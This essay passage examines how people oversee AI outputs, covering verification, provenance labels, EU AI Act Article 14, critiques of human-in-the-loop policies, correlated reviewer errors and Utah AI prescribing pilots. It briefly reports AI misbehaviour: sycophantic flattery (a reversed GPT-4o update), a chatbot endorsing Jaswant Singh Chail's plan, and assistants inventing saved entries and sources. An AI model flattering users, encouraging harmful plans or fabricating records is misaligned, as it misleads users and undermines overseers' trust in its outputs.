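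*To Trust or to Think* suggests keeping forcing for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. One can write this as a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *c* the chance that prompting the user leads to a correction if it is, *H* the harm the error would do, and *K* the cost of the prompt and the check. The prompt is worth its cost when:

*pcH* > *K*

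If an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prompt to check it would take the user one minute and correct 90% of errors, the prompt is worthwhile only when an error would be worse than losing about 111 minutes. A wasted walk to 51st Street would probably not be that serious, but sending money to the wrong account easily would be.

An assistant can often estimate *H* more easily than *p*. It can detect that a question concerns a drug, or that the next step will delete a file, even when it cannot detect that its answer is wrong. Basing prompts on stakes therefore partly avoids the problem of models misestimating their own accuracy. But if high-stakes answers are rarely wrong, nearly all the prompts will be false alarms, and *c* will fall if users start dismissing them. Users may also start to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that an answer is safe.

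### Letting software do the checking

People need to check less of a model's work themselves if something more reliable than the model checks it. The strictest version is a formal proof, whose steps are written precisely enough for a simple program, called a proof checker, to verify. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even understand the argument.

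Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs that made the properties false. A programmer can now accept a proven property of one of these libraries as automatically as Otto accepts an address, and with much better reason.

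The programmer still has to know which property was proved. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it would not show that the program calculates the right results or what happens with larger inputs. If she sees "verified" and concludes that the program is safe for every purpose, no proof checker will catch her mistake.

Even a simple statement of what a program must do can leave out something important. Suppose an assistant writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that the names always come out in alphabetical order. A program that throws all the names away also satisfies this, since an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also require that the output contain exactly the names that went in. Somebody has to notice the omission, which is much easier than checking the program line by line.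 If the assistant wrote both the statement and the proof, the programmer should read the statement herself.

Few everyday questions can be settled by proof, but simpler programs can do part of the checking. A program can compare a calculated dose with the maximum in an approved guide, or confirm that a sentence quoted from a contract appears there. It can run the same check on every answer, while a person might get bored. Like a proof checker, it finds only the kind of mistake that somebody programmed it to find.

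### Marking where an answer came from

Users need to know whether a saved entry that an assistant returns is really theirs and still up to date, and whether a new claim it makes is true. If the assistant presents both in the same friendly paragraph, they can't tell which of these to check. LLM-Otto had this problem with the invented museum in his list of favourite places.

A better design would show the saved entry in the user's own words, in a separate box, with its date and a link to the original. The software that finds the entry should fill the box without the model rewriting anything, because a model that can make up an entry can also make up its source. Any advice the assistant adds, such as "You should leave by 9:45", should appear outside the box. The assistant's earlier answers need their own label, because otherwise a claim it made up in March could reappear in June looking like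 something the user had written.

These labels could also be a more durable cue than a model's usual behavior, which may change with the next update. A label produced by ordinary software means the same thing whichever model wrote the rest of the answer, so users have time to learn how to respond to it. They could develop the kind of habit Clark has in mind, accepting boxed entries automatically and thinking about everything else.

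Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also call for technical systems that track where information comes from. They work at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, and have in mind a future in which AI agents get much of their information from other agents. A label reading only "from the web" would then be of little use if an AI wrote the web page. Users may also not look at labels, just as they may not look at sources, so the box should be recognisable at a glance, without a click.

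### What developers and theorists ask for

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave favours independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but it accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also compares trust in AI with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, whose claims people often can't verify for themselves. It describes such trust as appropriate if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to that reliability. This is close to what Clark and Palermos require of Otto.

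The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give more guidance on individual answers. They rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages bluffing but doesn't specify how often a model should hedge. A model that hedged everything would never give a confident wrong answer, but its users would soon learn to ignore the hedges. Both documents instruct models not to be sycophantic, though users may encourage sycophancy because they tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

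Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when a user is justified in relying on an answer. Appropriate reliance, as researchers usually measure it, can't settle this. Of two people who accept the same right answer, one may have examined the evidence while the other just liked its confident tone, and the measure treats them alike. Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions for professional work with high stakes, all of which an assistant must meet:

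- **Humility:** it makes the limits of its competence clear, tells users what to do about them, and keeps doing so when they ask follow-up questions.
- **Access:** users can see which evidence supports which claim, find out how the assistant retrieved it, and challenge the answer.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** it treats users as people who know things, and does not brush aside their experience.

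The second condition requires only that users be able to inspect the evidence, so a lawyer could accept most of an assistant's answers without checking and still be justified. But an assistant that was almost never wrong and could not show its evidence would fail this condition, although people rightly trust replacement lenses without knowing how they work. The requirement makes more sense for a lawyer, who may have to defend her advice to somebody else. The third condition also needs care, because an assistant that takes its user's experience seriously must still be able to tell him he is mistaken.

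Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers should treat AI as part of the user's self. They think safety has to come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other, rather than from controlling the AI alone. One reason they give is that AI influences what people pay attention to before they begin to deliberate, and ordinary oversight doesn't reach that stage. They worry about delegation only when it is unstructured, so they want boundaries around it, such as requirements for justification, signals of uncertainty and a variety of sources.

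These are mostly the same interventions that have had mixed results in trials. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is roughly how well one can predict the person's decisions from the AI's. But the score would be very high if the person copied every answer or the assistant always agreed with its user. To distinguish regulation from surrender, researchers would also need to know who was right when the two disagreed and whether the disagreement led to a better decision. Users also can't regulate errors they have no way of seeing, so developers still have to test and constrain the model.

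### An appointment, a contract and a dose

The man looking after his mother needs a different design for each of his three questions:

| Request | What the assistant shows | What he has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved appointment | His own entry, with its date and the hospital's letter | Nothing, unless something looks odd |
| Contract summary | Each point next to the clause it comes from, and a list of clauses left out | Read the clauses that matter to him before signing |
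| Drug dose | A figure from an approved guide, with the calculation | Supply some facts, then confirm the dose with the packet or a pharmacist |

For the appointment, the assistant can be as unobtrusive as Otto's notebook, because he saved the entry himself and software copies it unchanged. He could have typed the wrong time, as Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street, and the hospital may have moved the appointment since. Software can check for both problems by comparing the entry with the hospital's latest message, and interrupt him only if they differ.

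The contract is harder because a summary can mislead by what it leaves out. A link next to every point would help him check the summary's description of the fees, but it would not reveal a missing six-month notice period. The assistant could ask for his view first, by asking what he is worried about before it summarizes the contract. This suits him because he knows his mother's situation, even if he knows no contract law. A list of omitted clauses would cover some of what he didn't think to mention. He needs only one interruption, just before he signs, because until then he can easily fix a misunderstanding.

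Before it answers, the assistant should ask him for his mother's weight, the strength printed on the packet and what else she takes, all of which he knows or can find out. Her other medicines matter because one of them may contain the same painkiller. Asking him to guess the dose first would be pointless, because he has no idea what it should be. A program can then look up the dose, do the arithmetic and block any result above the maximum. The assistant should still tell him to confirm the figure with a pharmacist. Suppose the figure has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a ten-minute call would correct 90% of errors. By the rule above, the call is worth making if a wrong dose would take more than about eight days from his mother, and a serious overdose could take far more than that.

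## What oversight rules should ask of people and providers

When the man caring for his mother calls a pharmacist about her painkiller, the call protects her only if the pharmacist doesn't ask the same assistant he used. He can at least choose whom to ask, but people whose job application, benefit claim or prescription passes through an AI system usually can't. Laws and professional rules therefore increasingly specify who must check the output and how.

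### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Its Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must enable its overseers, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

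1. understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias);
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility asymmetric. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they must review each day.

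High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A general-purpose assistant does not become high-risk just because somebody asks it about a painkiller, so Article 14 gives little protection to the man and his mother.

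It doesn't yet protect anyone else either. The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

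Making overseers aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. The students in Skitka's study knew their monitoring aid could fail, but most still followed much of its wrong advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that in one clinical decision support case, the awareness provision fails "in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent".

Article 14 also requires only that overseers be able to override the system. Someone who accepted every output, as Otto accepts every entry in his notebook, would still have that ability. But under the article, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who never refuses an output doesn't reduce those risks. Overseers must at least be able to override the system in practice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding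 a person who can't overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. Under Article 14, the overseer can stay out of routine decisions and step in when something goes wrong, which the paper argues may protect people better if it is done well. This leaves some room for the unreflective trust that Clark defends, since an overseer could accept most outputs without scrutiny as long as something alerted her to the bad ones. However, staying aware of automation bias sounds a lot like being on guard, which Clark thinks would exclude the system from her mind, though that exclusion is not a problem for the law.

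### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. Green surveyed 41 of them and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

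Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced by a Wisconsin court that had considered his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Loomis objected that he could not properly challenge the score because the program's workings were a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using such scores if they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. The court thus allowed a program that the defendant could not inspect, partly because judges kept their discretion. But a judge who has read the warnings may still be influenced by the score.

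Green also worries that when a caseworker approves a wrong decision, the agency and its software vendor can blame her, even if she had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they take the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

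Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, acknowledge the criticism but consider the evidence mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' mistakes, and helpful ways of dividing the work between people and programs. In one such arrangement, a program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the program decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions.

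Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if she has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to reduce the risk. Controlling her own actions includes being able to pay attention, which a dull enough job can make impossible. Article 14's list mostly covers power and knowledge. A benefits officer with 200 cases a day might have both and still be unable to concentrate on any of the cases.

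They also argue that the first three conditions are sufficient for moral responsibility. This supports Green's complaint about blame, because an officer who lacks the knowledge or attention to notice an error does not meet the conditions for responsibility for it.

So the two papers disagree less about what overseers can do than about what to do until that is known. Whether a weak rule is better than none depends on what would happen without it. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, an overseer who catches one error in ten is an improvement, and she also gives people someone to complain to. If the public would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of a human check, the rule has contributed to errors that would not otherwise have occurred. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the promise is so popular. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability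 Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

Green's demand for evidence seems right in either case, and agencies could meet it fairly cheaply by adding known errors to an overseer's ordinary workload and counting how many she catches. Airport scanners similarly project false images of suspicious objects.

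### Two judges or one

Suppose a benefits officer reviews refusals drafted by an AI system. She is unsure about one, so she describes the case to her own AI assistant, which runs on the same model, and it agrees with the refusal. It is then unclear how many independent judgments the case has received.

Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking happens in the head, so on their view the officer is always separate from the assistant. If the drafting system counts as a judge, she is a second one, however much the assistant helped her. On Clark's view, it depends on how she treats the assistant's answers. If she scrutinises them, the assistant is a tool, and she is a second judge who has taken advice from a copy of the first. If she has long relied on the assistant and accepts its answers as she accepts her own memories, it may be part of her mind. Part of the mind reviewing the refusal would then be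 a copy of the system that drafted it, which is closer to one judge rereading its own work. Andrada's argument allows the assistant to be part of the officer's thinking even while she scrutinises it, so the reviewer could overlap with the drafting system and still provide a genuine check. Heersmink's dimensions allow for degrees, so the number of judges could fall between one and two.

The practical question is whether the reviewer tends to be wrong in the same cases as the system. The answers above are of little use to the person whose claim was refused, because a single mind can sometimes check itself well, as when Inga compares her memory of the museum's address with a street sign, and two separate minds can fail together if they both get the address from the same faulty map.

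For yes-or-no decisions, one can calculate how much this matters. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e*₁ of cases and the reviewer in a share *e*₂, and let *φ* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and, when the two error rates are equal, 1 if they always coincide. The share of cases in which both are wrong is:

*e*₁*e*₂ + *φ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

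If each is wrong 5% of the time, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. This is how many of them the reviewer would repeat:

| Correlation between errors | Errors repeated, out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 1 | 50 |

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better safeguard. A reviewer who was wrong in 20% of cases, but whose errors were independent of the system's, would repeat only 10 of its 50 errors, fewer than the more accurate reviewer with a correlation of 0.2. She would also dispute 190 of the 950 right decisions, so relying on her makes sense only if somebody has time to look into the disputes.

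Reviewers can adopt a system's errors even without a second assistant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. People anchored on the score, so their decisions followed the model's pattern.

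An agency could measure the assistant's effect on officers' reviews by having them judge similar cases with and without it, including some that the system is known to have got wrong. If officers repeat many more of the system's errors when they use the assistant, it is making them worse reviewers, even if they like using it. They could then record their own decision before seeing the system's, or use an assistant from a different company. A different assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not, since models may learn from much the same text.

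One rule in Article 14 seems to require independent checks. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for instance by matching a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule doesn't mention the tools these people use. If both see the software's score first, or ask the same assistant to compare the faces, their agreement could be much weaker evidence than two independent checks would provide.

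### Where different rules put the check

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the physician's role shrinks in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

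The early approvals protect those 100 patients, as long as the physician can recognise a bad prescription, but they reveal only common mistakes. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. If it made one with only 0.1% of patients, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among all 500. The physician's agreement is also weaker evidence if she sees the AI's choice before making her own. Having her prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice would be a better test.

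The weekly sample, by contrast, can reveal that the AI has got worse. If an update makes it wrong for 2% of patients and the physician checks 30 prescriptions a week, she has a 45% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week and 91% within four weeks. Meanwhile, other patients will have used the wrong treatment. This delay may be tolerable for acne cream, but not for a drug that could kill someone within a day. It would also make sense to restart the stages after a major change to the model, since the first 100 approvals were for a different version.

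An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has similar stages. Physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase and a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. They used the human check to justify continuing, just as Green would expect. That justification is reasonable if the physicians catch mistakes, but it no longer applies once the first phase ends. From then on, the state needs evidence about the AI itself.

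Utah has partly addressed Green's other worry, about blame. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month agreement between the Utah office and parties including Nolla Health's parent company, and it states that it does not endorse the company's AI. Anyone the AI physically harms can still take legal action against the company under any law the agreement doesn't waive, so the supervising physician may not be the only one held responsible for a mistake.

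AI agents also commonly ask users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. This rate doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. To show whether the approvals protect anyone, a developer would have to publish the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

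Another 2026 Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, suggests that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is closer to the oversight that Article 14 describes. This works only when a person can intervene before the damage is done. An agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can press a stop button, so its limits have to be set before it starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent is not effective enough by itself, Article 14 would require providers to design for oversight in advance.

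STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has chosen to check authors' understanding as well as their work. Its 2027 programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work.

The video can't show that a theorem is true, and an author could read out a script written by an AI assistant, so live questions would be a harder test. Still, the rule gives reviewers some evidence that a person who understands the argument has worked through it. That evidence matters more when the author and the reviewer may have used the same model, because the model agreeing with itself is only weak evidence that the proof is right.

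Overseers exist for the cases in which the assistant is wrong, so it is reasonable to test what they can do without it. A defender of the extended mind might object to any test of understanding, because if the assistant is part of the author's mind, examining her without it is like asking Otto for directions after taking away his notebook. That would be a fair complaint about a rule for giving credit, but oversight rules have a different purpose.

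Each kind of rule can reveal something that the others miss:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every output | A mistake, before it does harm | Mistakes the reviewer can't see or waves through |
| Review of a sample afterwards | A high or rising error rate | Rare mistakes, and harm done before the review |
| Test of understanding | A person who couldn't spot a mistake | A false result that somebody explains well |

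*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining types of oversight according to the stakes. Having a person approve each decision gives the most control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The book therefore reserves it for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and has overseers monitor the rest. Their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and they should not be penalized if overriding it makes them miss a target. A course on automation bias won't remove the pressure on an officer who has to clear 200 cases a day and falls further behind each time she questions a refusal.

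### When the provider changes the assistant

These rules all protect people from a machine's mistakes, but the extended mind thesis also suggests a duty not to interfere with the tools people think with. Clark and Chalmers ended their 1998 paper by suggesting that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Tearing pages out of Otto's notebook would then be more like damaging his memory than his property.

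Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, apply a similar idea to AI assistants. They object to companies, regulators and clinicians treating people as confused for having long, personal conversations with chatbots. Some people, including some who are autistic or otherwise neurodivergent, may do some of their best thinking in such conversations. The assistant doesn't tire or penalise unusual ways of communicating. When the provider cuts a conversation short, summarises its earlier part or withdraws the model, these users may lose a way of working that they can't easily rebuild.

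Bye and Kuhlmann describe such changes as interventions in users' thinking that providers should have to justify. They base this on cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes. They argue that even if an assistant only supports a user's reasoning and isn't literally part of her mind, disrupting that support calls for a justification in proportion to what she loses. They propose a public register in which providers would record changes to models, memory and the handling of long conversations, with the evidence for each change. Users would also have more control over what an assistant stores and could challenge how a restriction applied to them.

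One of Bye and Kuhlmann's examples is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested, and Bye and Kuhlmann complain that commentators took the protests as a sign of dangerous dependence instead of asking what people had lost.

One objection is that such a duty would protect harmful dependence. Withdrawing Sarai, the chatbot that told Jaswant Singh Chail his plan was wise, might have been the kindest option. The extended mind thesis makes this problem worse, because a right that depended on users accepting outputs automatically would protect the least careful users most.

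Bye and Kuhlmann accept that dependence, exploitation and the reinforcement of delusions are real harms, and that intervention is sometimes right. They want providers to distinguish harmful use from helpful use instead of presuming that every user is at risk. They compare this to how doctors assess each patient when prescribing addictive drugs. But an AI company would have to examine people's private conversations to assess them individually, which raises the concern about mental privacy that Clowes and colleagues connect with the extended mind.

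They also think that users are often uniquely placed to say whether an assistant helps them think. Users do know best whether a change has disrupted their work, but they are less reliable judges of whether the assistant was good for them. In studies by Cheng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues, people tended to rate conversations highly when the assistant flattered them or led them to false beliefs. A protest at the loss of a model is therefore evidence that people valued it, but not that it helped them.

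These objections count against a right to keep an assistant unchanged. They have much less force against a duty to give notice and reasons. Interfering with a person's body can be justified too, but a surgeon normally has to explain the operation and get consent first. How much a provider owes its users should depend on what it is changing:

- **Saved material:** The provider should not alter or delete what a user has stored without warning, and should let her take a copy elsewhere. This is the closest case to Otto's notebook, and a copy of her own notes does little to prolong a harmful dependence.
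- **The model:** The provider should announce a replacement in advance, describe the known differences, and keep the old version available for a while if it is safe. Users have no good claim to keep a model's errors.
- **Urgent repairs:** The provider should act at once and explain afterwards. When OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a month's notice would have meant another month of flattery.

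A public register would also help overseers, whether or not the extended mind thesis is right. An unannounced update can make much of a benefits officer's experience with a system out of date. Article 14 requires that she can understand what the system can and can't do. When the model changes, her employer should tell her and repeat the test with known errors before relying on her approval again.
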